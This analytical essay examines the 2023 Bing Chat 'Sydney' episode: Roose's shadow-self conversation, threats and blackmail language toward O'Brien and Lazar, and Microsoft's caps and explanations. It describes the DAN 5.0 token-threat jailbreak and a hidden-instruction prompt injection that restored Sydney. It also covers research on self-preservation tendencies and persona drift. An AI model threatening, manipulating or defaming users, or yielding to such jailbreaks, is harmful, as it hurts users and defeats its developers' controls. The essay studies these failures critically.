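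Roose began by asking about the chatbot's code name and rules, and it wrote that it was happy with the rules. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden and repressed desires. The chatbot wrote that it doubted it had one. Roose asked it to try to tap into one anyway and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It replied, with the caveat that "this is not the real me", that its shadow self was tired of the Bing team's control and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

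Roose asked what destructive acts this shadow self might enjoy. The chatbot wrote a list, but a stock apology replaced it. He asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical and broke no rules, and got a list that included spreading malware and manipulating users into dangerous acts. When he asked for something darker, the chatbot wrote about a deadly virus and nuclear codes, but that answer vanished too.

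The chatbot then asked to change the subject. When Roose urged it to continue "as a friend", it called him pushy and manipulative and told him to leave it alone. He apologised and asked about its favourite employees at Microsoft and OpenAI. It invented three, Alice, Bob and Carol, and when he asked for surnames it gave Smith, Jones and Lee. Roose expressed sympathy that these people would not tell it their real names.

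About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot declared its love for Roose. The transcript shows a lead-up to this declaration, which Roose's column describes as coming "out of nowhere". The chatbot had asked whether Roose trusted and liked it, and he had said he did. It offered to ask a question, tell a secret or give a hug. Roose suggested a secret, "something you've never told anyone". The chatbot then said that it was Sydney and was in love with him. A dramatic confession of some kind was to be expected after that exchange, although Roose had given no hint that he wanted a declaration of love.

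The chatbot's next replies are harder to attribute to Roose. When he said he was married, it told him that he and his spouse did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. He tried repeatedly to change the subject. When he asked about films, it brought up films about the two of them, and when he asked about programming languages, it brought up "the language of love". It answered his request for help buying a rake with several sensible paragraphs about rakes, but was soon writing about love again.

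Roose asked for the dark fantasies, over the chatbot's objections and despite a filter, but he did not ask for the hour of romantic talk. He asked several times, in plain words, to talk about something else, and a search engine should have complied.

### The Associated Press and Seth Lazar

On 15 February Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the AP, asked Bing Chat about its past mistakes, which the press had already covered. It denied making them and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s, and described him as short, with an ugly face and bad teeth.

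O'Brien asked critical questions, but the AP does not describe him as asking for insults. The AP's first-hand account is more reliable than an anonymous screenshot, but it gives quotations and a description rather than the full transcript, so readers cannot judge how hard he pushed.

The next day the AP asked Microsoft about the behaviour and got no answer. Bing Chat did respond, calling the reports unfair and saying it did not "recall" comparing anyone to Hitler. This is worthless as a denial because the chatbot kept no memory between sessions.

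Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording of his exchange with the chatbot on 16 February. It shows the chatbot writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", among other threats, and then deleting the message. A recording in which text appears and disappears is harder to fake than a still image. In a tweet reproduced by My Modern Met (2023), Lazar joked that Sydney was threatening to kill him for "exposing its plans" to Roose. He had presumably brought up Roose's conversation, but the press reports do not give the prompts that led to the threat, so it is unclear how much he provoked it.

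Lazar, Roose and O'Brien all saw answers disappear. Microsoft evidently had a filter that recognised these messages as unacceptable, but it deleted them after the user had had time to read them. After one answer to O'Brien was deleted, the chatbot offered a "fun fact" about the full name of the cereal mascot Cap'n Crunch.

Other users deliberately provoked the chatbot. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite, and it produced a character called Venom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #1*, a blog roundup of the week, judged that a journalist from The Verge had "clearly primed" the chatbot before it claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. It called another user a rude liar, and Mowshowitz noted that the user did appear to be lying, having posed as a specific other person with superpowers. These exchanges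 resemble the DAN jailbreaks more than they resemble the argument about Avatar.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, on the night of 15 February, before Roose's column appeared. It reported that 71 percent of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were positive. It conceded that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or did not match its "designed tone".

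The post offered two reasons. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the questioner's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never run into it. Scott told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, though he too thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. The next section discusses why the chatbot behaved this way, but the claim about length can be checked against the exchanges themselves.

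Microsoft's explanation that long chats could provoke such replies fits Roose's conversation well and some of the others badly. The AP found that the chatbot became defensive after "just a handful of questions". Von Hagen may have needed only one, because the reply that Willison reproduced opens with "Hello, this is Bing", and the leaked rules told the chatbot to introduce itself that way only at the start of a conversation.

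Microsoft also argued that the failures were rare. Frank Shaw, a spokesman, told The Washington Post that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. That leaves up to a tenth with 15 or more, which is a lot of conversations for a product with so many testers. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice-president, told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful" among what were by then a million testers (WHYY, *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, 2023). But Mehdi could only count the cases Microsoft knew about, and the company had already missed complaints on its own forum. The true rate was probably low, but nobody outside Microsoft could tell how low.

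Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the AP that it was "disingenuous" to describe Bing Chat's failures as a matter of "tone" when the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

In his best-known remark, Scott told Roose that theirs was "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having" and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". In its post, Microsoft made the milder claim that development could not happen "solely in the lab". That is reasonable, because a company's testers will not think of everything that a million strangers try. Scott's version is doubtful. Testers could have spent two hours asking the chatbot about its feelings, and Microsoft had already seen users provoke its chatbot Tay in 2016.

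Gupta's complaint, if genuine, undermines the idea that Microsoft had to launch in February to find the problem, because a user had already found it and written to the company. The complaint doesn't directly refute Scott, since the Indian trial was itself a test on the public.

### Limits on the conversation

On 17 February, the day after Roose's column, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. Microsoft explained in a further post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again, which also removed any tone that had built up.

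Bing Chat also began refusing to discuss certain subjects. The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023), a Bloomberg story, describes a reporter's friendly chat on 22 February. When the reporter clicked on a follow-up question Bing had suggested, "How do you feel about being a search engine?", the chatbot said it preferred not to continue the conversation. When she asked whether she could call it Sydney, it replied, "This conversation is over. Goodbye." Microsoft did not confirm a ban on the topic and said only that it was tuning its "techniques and limits". It had also changed the system prompt to instruct the chatbot to end conversations in which it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss its own sentience.

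Many users hated the changes. Some called the product useless, and others, who believed Sydney was sentient, accused Microsoft of lobotomising it. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone using Bing for real research would keep losing the context after five messages. Lesley Stahl, who tried the chatbot before and after the changes for the CBS programme 60 Minutes, had found it frightening, but she also told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that it had been "loads of fun" and "now it's not fun".

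Microsoft began loosening the limits within days. In a post on 21 February, it acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back and raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day. The daily cap rose to 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Digital Trends (2023) reported limits of 10 turns per session and 120 per day from 8 March. By the end of the month they were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Both caps had quadrupled in six weeks. Microsoft also let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" chat tones.

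Unlike Tay, Bing Chat stayed online throughout, and Microsoft kept expanding it. On 22 February the company announced it was bringing the chatbot to smartphones. O'Brien (2023), whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler a week earlier, was one of the reporters who covered the announcement in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*

Smith told Stahl that the chatbot had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of conversation Microsoft had not anticipated, and that engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours. CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, which includes the interview, mentions limits on the number of questions and the length of conversations as one of the fixes. Such limits reduce exposure to this behavior. A five-turn limit would have prevented Roose's conversation, because the chatbot began professing its love long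 after the fifth turn, but it does not change what the same model would write on turn 60. It also does little about a threat in the first reply, for which Microsoft had to rely on its ban on certain subjects.

The loosening of the caps is better evidence that Bing Chat had improved than the caps themselves were. By the end of March a session could run to 20 turns, past the point where Microsoft had said the trouble started, and Mehdi attributed the higher limits to "steady progress" by the engineers. The company may well have improved the model or its filters by then, but it may also have accepted the remaining risk to keep its users happy. To find out, someone would have had to try the old provocations on the new version in long sessions without the extra restrictions, and Microsoft reported no such test in its announcements.

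There were also signs that users could still bring back the old behaviour. Within days of the first caps, users posted apparent workarounds, and Mowshowitz found it "hard to say" how dead Sydney was. Cristiano Giardina later built a website, Bring Sydney Back, that contained instructions hidden from human visitors. When Bing Chat read the page, those instructions overrode its system prompt and the Sydney character returned. This was prompt injection in the strict sense, and it worked after Microsoft's president had described the product as fixed.

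## Why Bing Chat misbehaved, and what that says about trained politeness

Bing Chat's outbursts are evidence about the training that made ChatGPT polite only if Bing Chat went through the same training. In February 2023 neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had said whether it had. Outsiders had to infer the answer from the chatbot's replies, a few remarks by Microsoft staff and what they knew about language models, and they reached quite different conclusions.

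### Hubinger's worry about larger models

Microsoft had said that the new Bing ran on a more powerful model than ChatGPT's. Evan Hubinger, the researcher who had collected examples of Bing Chat's hostility, suggested that this might explain the hostility. His "scary hypothesis" was that failures in which a chatbot acts as though it had its own aims might be harder to remove from larger and more capable models. If so, the training that had worked on ChatGPT would work less well on each bigger model that followed.

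Some evidence for this came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which researchers at Anthropic published in December 2022. It compared how models of different sizes answered questions about matters such as their own survival. Small models chose the self-preserving answer about half the time, as they would by guessing. The two largest, with 22 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chose it about 60 percent of the time before any RLHF, and the tendency also grew with more RLHF. The rise was modest and was measured by questionnaire. It also applied only to models playing an assistant character, though Bing Chat was playing one too.

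*Inverse Scaling* (2023) makes the hypothesis seem less strange. It collected tasks on which larger models did worse, in some cases because they imitated undesirable patterns in their training data. But it also describes trends that reversed as models grew further, so a trend across a few model sizes is a poor basis for predicting how the next larger model will perform.

The Anthropic paper also found that large models tended to agree with whatever views a user expressed, but Bing Chat was notorious for arguing. One researcher who tried to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models found the tendency in some that had been further trained on human judgements, but in none of the base models. If that pattern holds generally, Bing Chat's quarrelsomeness is a small sign that it was closer to a base model than ChatGPT was, which would point to its training rather than its size as the cause of its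 behaviour.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 was a better test of whether size explained Sydney's behavior. OpenAI had spent six months training the model further with human feedback, and GPT-4 did not become known for threatening its users. Microsoft confirmed at about the same time that Bing Chat had been running on a version of GPT-4. Two chatbots built on the same family of model had behaved very differently, so size can't be the main explanation for Sydney. Hubinger could still be right about later, much larger models.

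Hubinger had put it forward as one possibility among several, and the discussion of the collection raised some more mundane ones. The companies might have given their raters different instructions, or pushed the model too hard towards a flawed reward. The same training might also produce different characters on different runs.

### Branwen's explanation

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that Microsoft had skipped RLHF for Bing Chat because OpenAI would not share the feedback data and methods behind ChatGPT. He thought Microsoft had instead hurriedly trained an early GPT-4 to imitate sample conversations. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, called this speculation but said it matched some of his own suspicions.

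The difference between the two kinds of training matters most when a conversation goes wrong. When a user takes the conversation beyond what the supervised fine-tuning examples covered, the model falls back on what the base model learned about how such text generally continues. Each odd reply then becomes part of the text the model continues next, so errors build on one another. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, so it provides some correction for mistakes the model actually makes.

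Branwen thought Bing Chat's writing read like that of a model without that correction. It fell into repetitive loops, which are common in base models and which human raters would presumably penalize. It would attempt unrhymed poems, which ChatGPT generally would not. When a conversation turned strange, Bing Chat got steadily stranger, while ChatGPT tended to return to its usual tone.

The timing also seemed to fit, since Microsoft launched Bing Chat only ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and RLHF is difficult to set up. Branwen conceded that Microsoft might have had more time, because it had seen the new model in the summer of 2022, but still thought six months was short for reproducing work that had taken OpenAI years.

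Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering team for responsible AI, said in a presentation on the new Bing that the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning". Her team had also built a simulator in which the model played a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing. The model then labelled the results, following guidelines the team had adapted from those used by human experts. Bird did not mention reinforcement learning, and Branwen thought anyone who had used it would have mentioned it.

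This is weaker evidence than it looks. Many researchers use "fine-tuning" to include RLHF, and a talk for a general audience can leave out a technical step. Branwen also took the simulator's thousands of conversations as a sign that the model misbehaved easily, but Bird described them only as "potentially harmful" and did not say how many went wrong.

A tweet by Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who had missed the early complaints, is similarly ambiguous. On 1 March he wrote that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. Branwen read this as a hint that RLHF was new to Bing. It could just as well mean that Bing had used RLHF from the start and now had more than one model trained with it.

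### What has been confirmed

Branwen later added a note to the argument, saying it "has now been confirmed" that Sydney was a GPT-4 without RLHF. The part about GPT-4 has been confirmed. Microsoft (2023) lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind the new Bing, and its March announcement referred to an early version of the model. Branwen had predicted this correctly, but wavered after an anonymous tip that the model was not GPT-4.

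For the part about RLHF, Branwen relied on a Wall Street Journal report, which Roach summarises in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft went ahead with the release even though, according to the Journal's unnamed sources, OpenAI had advised it to move more slowly. OpenAI reportedly warned of the risks of releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 that "hadn't been given more training", and said it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

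The report does not say that the missing training was RLHF, or that the model had received no RLHF. Poorly done RLHF would also be consistent with the warning. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing’s chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, an essay from a careers charity that works on AI risk, suggested that Microsoft might have used too little data, poor data or a worse version of the algorithm. Branwen raised the possibility that the model had been through RLHF, but that Microsoft's later supervised training had largely undone it.

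The model's identity is confirmed and the warning is reported, but the absence of RLHF is an inference. It is a fairly good one, because the warning, the haste and the style of the replies all support it, though no one at either company seems to have stated it publicly.

The warning was accurate, but it still warrants a little caution. The Journal described the two companies as both partners and competitors, whose sales teams sometimes pitched the same customers. Some Microsoft employees had feared that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want Bing delayed, and people there had a reason to say afterwards that the failure was Microsoft's.

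### The test in India and OpenAI's safety board

Microsoft may also have bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, which it had set up with OpenAI to review powerful models before release. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, a New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

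Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. The company did not confirm that they had until after the New Yorker published its investigation. Microsoft has said elsewhere that the joint board's procedures date from 2021 and that the companies used them for GPT-4. That statement and the later confirmation could both be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 at some point but not before the Indian tests.

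Deepa Gupta, who complained about a rude Sydney in November 2022, may have been using GPT-4 months before the rest of the world. But Parakhin described the chatbot in those markets as a series of "gradual iterations", which began with an older Microsoft model and ended with OpenAI's best one, so she could also have been using a version in between.

OpenAI's safety procedures came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety there, testified for Musk's side. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell said the company was turning from research towards commercial products, and that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was closing two of its safety teams. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied, but did not accept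 that the company's mission necessarily needed that much.

All this supports the view that commercial pressure was a major cause of Bing Chat's misbehavior. It is weaker evidence about whether a company that took its time would have avoided the problem.

### Narayanan's four possibilities and Marcus's fifth

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had objected to Microsoft's talk of "tone", listed four possible explanations for Bing Chat's misbehavior. Marcus went through them in an essay for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, and added a fifth.

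Bing Chat had some guardrails, although the simplest possibility Narayanan raised was that it was a new model, perhaps GPT-4, with none. He was right about the model. But as 80,000 Hours pointed out, Bing Chat was often polite, had a fairly coherent personality and frequently refused to discuss racist or harmful material. It even ended its most threatening messages with smiling emojis. A raw base model would not do all that reliably. Bing Chat seems to have learned some of what an assistant should do, but badly.

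Narayanan also wondered whether Microsoft had a filter that was too annoying to use in a search engine, or had switched one off for the limited release to find out what could go wrong. But Roose and others watched a filter delete messages, so at least one was running. Parakhin called the hostility "a genuine surprise" and said his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and the usual responsible-AI problems. He had an interest in saying so, but a company that had removed a filter to look for this kind of failure would probably have noticed it sooner.

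The remaining possibility is that Microsoft relied on prompt engineering, meaning carefully worded instructions in the system prompt, and did not anticipate what could go wrong. The long list of leaked rules and Parakhin's surprise make this the most plausible of the four explanations, but it is incomplete, because Bird's talk shows that Microsoft did more than write instructions.

Marcus added that Microsoft might have applied the RLHF that worked for ChatGPT to a newer model, and that it had failed to transfer. This explanation would be the most worrying for anyone who relies on RLHF. Marcus compared the failure to DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari games at record levels but broke down when researchers moved the paddle in Breakout by a few pixels. If RLHF were that fragile, a company might have to repeat all of it for every new model, and users could never assume that an update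 was as safe as the previous version.

RLHF changes the numbers inside a particular model, so Microsoft could not have added ChatGPT's politeness to GPT-4 as a separate part. It could have reused the old reward model to train the new chatbot, but the reward model would then have been scoring answers unlike any its human raters had compared, and its scores might have been badly wrong. This mechanism is possible, but Marcus had no evidence that Microsoft had tried it, and what has come out since fits Branwen's explanation better.

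### How much the outbursts should change anyone's mind

Marcus's and Branwen's explanations have opposite consequences for the illusion of control. If RLHF failed to transfer, as Marcus suggests, Bing Chat directly demonstrated that trained politeness is brittle. Branwen's explanation is that Microsoft skipped RLHF, in which case the episode showed how a chatbot behaves without it.

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on this. None of them is a measurement. Suppose that a chatbot with RLHF has a 0.5 probability of producing outbursts like Sydney's if RLHF politeness is brittle, and a 0.05 probability if it is robust. If Bing Chat certainly had RLHF, the outbursts favour brittleness by

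$$\frac{P(\text{outbursts} \mid \text{brittle})}{P(\text{outbursts} \mid \text{robust})} = \frac{0.5}{0.05} = 10$$

Someone who had thought brittle and robust equally likely should now be about 91 percent confident that RLHF politeness is brittle.

Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Bing Chat had no RLHF, and that outbursts then have a probability of 0.5 whether RLHF is brittle or not, since it played no part. The ratio becomes

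$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.50}{0.41} \approx 1.2$$

The same person should end up only about 55 percent confident, because even a 20 percent chance that Microsoft skipped RLHF would cut the ratio from 10 to about 3.6. If Microsoft did skip it, the outbursts were likely under either view and so are weak evidence for choosing between the two.

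The 80 percent has to come from evidence other than the outbursts, such as the reported warning or the hurried schedule. Part of Branwen's case is that Bing Chat behaved like a model without RLHF, so it already draws on the outbursts. Using them to reach the 80 percent and then again in the calculation would count them twice.

One reader found Branwen's argument somewhat reassuring, because it meant Sydney was no evidence that OpenAI's kind of RLHF fails in larger models. Branwen agreed but replied that the ChatGPT jailbreaks had already shown problems with RLHF. Branwen was right. Sydney got more attention for its menace, but the DAN prompts were better evidence of those problems because ChatGPT had certainly been trained with RLHF.

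### Habryka's opposite inference

Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano had been arguing about whether RLHF research had done more harm than good, and Habryka thought Sydney showed how much RLHF had achieved. Christiano had said that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good conversations worked nearly as well. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so a large part of the reason for ChatGPT's success.

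Bing Chat looked like a test of this. If Branwen was right, Microsoft had used the next best method on a stronger model. Habryka called the resulting product "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

The prediction fits Parakhin's mention of "RLHFed models" in March, though that remark doesn't establish when Microsoft began using them. The inference has several weaknesses. It relies on Branwen's guess about the training. Bing Chat also differed from ChatGPT in its model, its system prompt and its access to the web, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA had no RLHF either, and did not repeat themselves as Bing Chat did. Microsoft might just have used bad data. Habryka found this plausible but doubted it enough to offer a bet that,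 with only more supervised training, Bing Chat would still have much worse failures than ChatGPT.

"Unviable" was also too harsh, since Microsoft kept the product online and many users wanted the long conversations back. But if a missing stage of training does explain much of Sydney's behaviour, Habryka was right that RLHF made a large difference to how a chatbot behaved with ordinary users who were not trying to break it. Critics of polite chatbots tend to overlook this. It is compatible with RLHF's failure against DAN, but it means a well-informed person could have watched Sydney threaten people and become more confident in ChatGPT's training.

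### Long chats, search results and the system prompt

A lack of RLHF might explain why Bing Chat misbehaved so easily, but it does not explain what triggered the misbehavior in one conversation when the chatbot stayed polite in most others.

Parakhin's account of the long chats was more specific than Microsoft's official one. Tags in the text show the model who wrote each message. In long exchanges, he said, the model lost track of who had written what and simply continued the pattern, so an argument would probably go on. If a user wrote rude or strange messages for several turns, the model could end up predicting the user's next message instead of replying. On this account, Bing Chat's hostility was partly a continuation of the user's own.

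This also helps explain why Microsoft's tests missed the problem. Most people used Bing for one to three turns. Microsoft had the model attack itself in simulated conversations, but Parakhin admitted that the model was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". The explanation does not cover the hostile replies that came early in a conversation or were directed at users who had been civil.

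Research on newer models suggests that a chatbot's character can slip without confused tags. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found consistent patterns of change in these numbers, called directions, that corresponded to traits such as malice and flattery. They could use these directions to monitor shifts in a chatbot's personality during use.

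*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), describes behaviour closer to Sydney's. They had several models play a wide range of characters and found that the resulting patterns of internal activity differed mainly in how far they were from the model's usual helpful assistant. Some ordinary conversations moved the models away from that assistant and towards bizarre or harmful replies, often when a user pressed a model to reflect on its own nature or was emotionally vulnerable. Keeping the internal activity within a fixed range along this dimension made the models steadier and helped against jailbreaks that ask for a different character. The researchers concluded that training had only "loosely" tied the models to the assistant.

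Roose spent much of an hour asking Bing Chat about its hidden self, the kind of conversation that made these later models drift. The research can't show what happened inside Bing Chat, because nobody outside the companies could examine it. But the later models had been through full assistant training, so their drift is some evidence that trained politeness is brittle, even if Microsoft skipped RLHF and Sydney is therefore weaker evidence.

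Search results also caused trouble. When a user asked Bing Chat about itself or about a person who had written about it, the chatbot looked the subject up, as it did for von Hagen, and added what it found to the text it was continuing. Branwen saw a possible loop in which people would post Sydney's wildest replies, Bing would index them within hours, and the model would use them as a description of how Sydney talks. By mid-February Bing Chat was retrieving Branwen's own comments, and Branwen warned readers not to treat its later replies as clean evidence.

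The loop could have made Sydney more extreme and more consistent after the story broke, but it can't have started the behaviour. The argument about the year came before most of the publicity, and Gupta's complaint came even earlier.

The system prompt's role is harder to judge. One reader of Hubinger's collection noticed Bing Chat using the prompt's phrase "confidential and permanent" where "permanent" made no sense, and suspected that instructions to resist manipulation had made the chatbot aggressive. That would explain the threat to von Hagen much better than it would explain a quarrel over cinema times.

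The public did not have the whole prompt either. Parakhin indicated that the real prompt included sample exchanges, which most of the leaked versions lacked. Branwen suspected that the model had partly invented the leaked text, or memorised it in training. But another user reported that the text changed when Microsoft updated Bing, as a live prompt would, and Microsoft had confirmed that the rules were genuine. The missing examples could have mattered a good deal, because a model picks up tone from examples at least as readily as from rules.

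### Whether the threats show misalignment

Hubinger called Bing Chat "blatantly, aggressively misaligned", while the essay from 80,000 Hours concluded that Bing "isn't a misalignment failure". Both writers were worried about catastrophe from AI, and they agreed on most of the facts about Bing.

The essay accepted that Bing Chat did things its designers did not want. But it argued that misalignment that could lead to catastrophe requires a system that has something like a goal and makes plans to achieve it. Such a system would have reason to protect itself and gain power, because both help with almost any goal. Bing Chat probably had no goals in this sense. Its threats had better explanations, such as a rushed release and poor training, and the essay compared them to the bugs in a notoriously broken video game.

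There is a strong case that Bing Chat's words came from imitation. The internet is full of ordinary abuse, melodramatic confessions and stories about machines that turn on their makers. A model that is accused of something, or invited to reveal its dark side, can produce a threat because a threat is a likely continuation, without needing any wish to hurt anyone. Bing Chat also switched quickly from menace to emojis, and from love to advice about rakes and back, which looks more like unstable role-play than a plan.

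Even if every hostile sentence was imitation, Bing Chat was still misaligned in the broad sense, because neither Microsoft nor its users intended the threats. The essay uses a narrower meaning of misalignment, which suits its question about catastrophe but makes the phrase "isn't a misalignment failure" sound more reassuring than the argument behind it.

A critic of Hubinger's collection argued that most of what Bing Chat did against Microsoft's wishes was probably just inventing sources, so a list full of threats misrepresented its faults. The reply was that threatening customers is far more serious for Microsoft than a false citation, and that ChatGPT also made things up but was very hard to provoke into threats. The threats therefore needed explaining, even if they were rare.

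The remaining disagreement is about prediction. If Bing Chat had been pursuing a goal, it should have pursued it across different conversations and adjusted its methods when one failed. The transcripts don't show this, but Bing Chat had little opportunity to do it because it had no memory between sessions. The essay's author admitted being unsure what "having goals" means, and counted that as a reason to doubt the whole argument from goals to power-seeking. The same uncertainty makes it hard to be sure that an imitator is harmless. If a model imitating a blackmailer had access to someone's email, it might send a threat as part of the imitation. Bing Chat had no such access, so its conversations can't show whether it would have done so.

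## How the press explained the failures

Bing Chat still had a waiting list in February 2023, so most people learned about Sydney's outbursts from screenshots and news stories rather than from using it. Their conclusions therefore depended partly on how journalists explained the failures.

Media researchers call such an explanation a frame, meaning an account of what kind of problem an event is. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) mapped the frames people use for AI, drawing on 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 57 interviews with AI professionals. People disagreed about whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, whether its makers design its abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, and whether to slow AI down or speed it up. All of these arguments came up in coverage of Bing Chat and DAN.

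### Five frames

The most eye-catching stories treated Bing Chat as a machine with feelings. Headlines collected on one Google News page reported that it "feels sad and scared" and that it wanted to unleash destruction on the internet. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023), a Fortune story, explained in the rest of its headline that the bot "gets emotional if it works for too long". When Microsoft declined further comment to the Associated Press, Matt O'Brien wrote that "Bing itself agreed to comment", a line Willison singled out on his blog.

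Few of these reporters believed the chatbot felt anything. O'Brien knew it could not think or feel, but its hostility still stunned him, according to an NPR story carried by GBH (2023). Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed Microsoft for the confusion. In a tweet preserved in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), he called it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had emotions.

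Other stories described a product rushed out in a race with Google. O'Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, wrote that Microsoft was "racing" the technology to consumers ahead of Google. The Washington Post also placed its story about DAN in the context of this race. Google had answered the new Bing by announcing a chatbot called Bard, and its share price fell when Bard made a factual error in the announcement. By this explanation, the companies might have known how to build a well-behaved chatbot but did not take the time.

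Many people just found Bing Chat funny. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) is about an unpredictable product, but its headline also presents the product as entertaining. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *Microsoft Bing is being called an ‘emotionally manipulative liar’* (2023) summarised The Verge's story and reported that users were amused. In a Verge column that techyes reposted, Adi Robertson described laughing out loud at the line "I have been a good Bing".

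Reporters who explained the mechanism usually described a text predictor continuing the scenario a user had set up. The Washington Post did this for DAN 5.0, the version of the jailbreak that went viral. Users told ChatGPT that it had 35 tokens, that it would lose some each time it dropped the DAN character, and that it would cease to exist at zero. The threat worked even though users could not carry it out. Drawing on the computer scientist Luis Ceze, the Post explained that ChatGPT was producing a plausible response to a death threat, which was to act afraid and comply, without actually being afraid.

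OpenAI gave a milder version of this explanation. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) describes a blog post in which the company explained that its models pick up biases from billions of sentences and that human reviewers then fine-tune the models. OpenAI called the remaining biases "bugs, not features". The post would not have contradicted readers who already thought that chatbots had a shrinking list of bugs.

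The remaining explanation, that Bing Chat's makers could not control it, bears most directly on the belief that chatbots were under control. *Bing Unbound*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, concluded that even the most advanced text generators were "alarmingly unpredictable". It grouped Bing Chat with Galactica and the users who had got past ChatGPT's filters, and predicted that people would study for years how the chatbot had "hopped the guardrails". But the article ended by saying that such slip-ups were relatively rare and expressing optimism about better performance.

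Journalists often used several frames in one story. Dazed said Bing Chat was plunged into "the depths of despair" when it could not remember an earlier conversation. The same article explained that some of the strangest exchanges came from users exploiting the chatbot, as others had done with ChatGPT.

### Roose's two columns

Kevin Roose's coverage of the new Bing changed in about a week. *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that nearly 100 journalists and analysts attended the launch on 7 February. Roose was among the journalists with early access. In *Bing (Yes, Bing) Just Made Search Interesting Again* (2023), he compared his "sense of awe" to what he felt when he first used Google. Newser quotes his conclusion that he would make Bing his default search engine. He acknowledged some glitches but thought that "fixating" on them risked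 missing what was amazing about the tools.

Roose wrote his second column after the two-hour conversation in which Bing Chat declared its love for him. The Irish Times also ran it as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why*. In it, he took back his endorsement and wrote that the AI in Bing was "not ready for human contact". He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. He worried that they would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to do harm, and might eventually be able to carry out dangerous acts themselves.

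This was a change from December, when he had expected OpenAI to close ChatGPT's loopholes, but only partly a change of mind about control. He worried mainly about what a chatbot might do to its users. He did not ask whether anyone had a training method that could reliably prevent such harm, and he quoted only Microsoft's Kevin Scott on the causes.

Roose also described Sydney in conflicting ways. Early in the column he compared it to a "moody, manic-depressive teenager" trapped inside a search engine. Near the end he wrote that it was not sentient and was guessing at likely answers. He suggested that it might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his own questions might have set the tone. Still, Next Big Idea Club recalled that the transcript left many people wondering whether Sydney was sentient.

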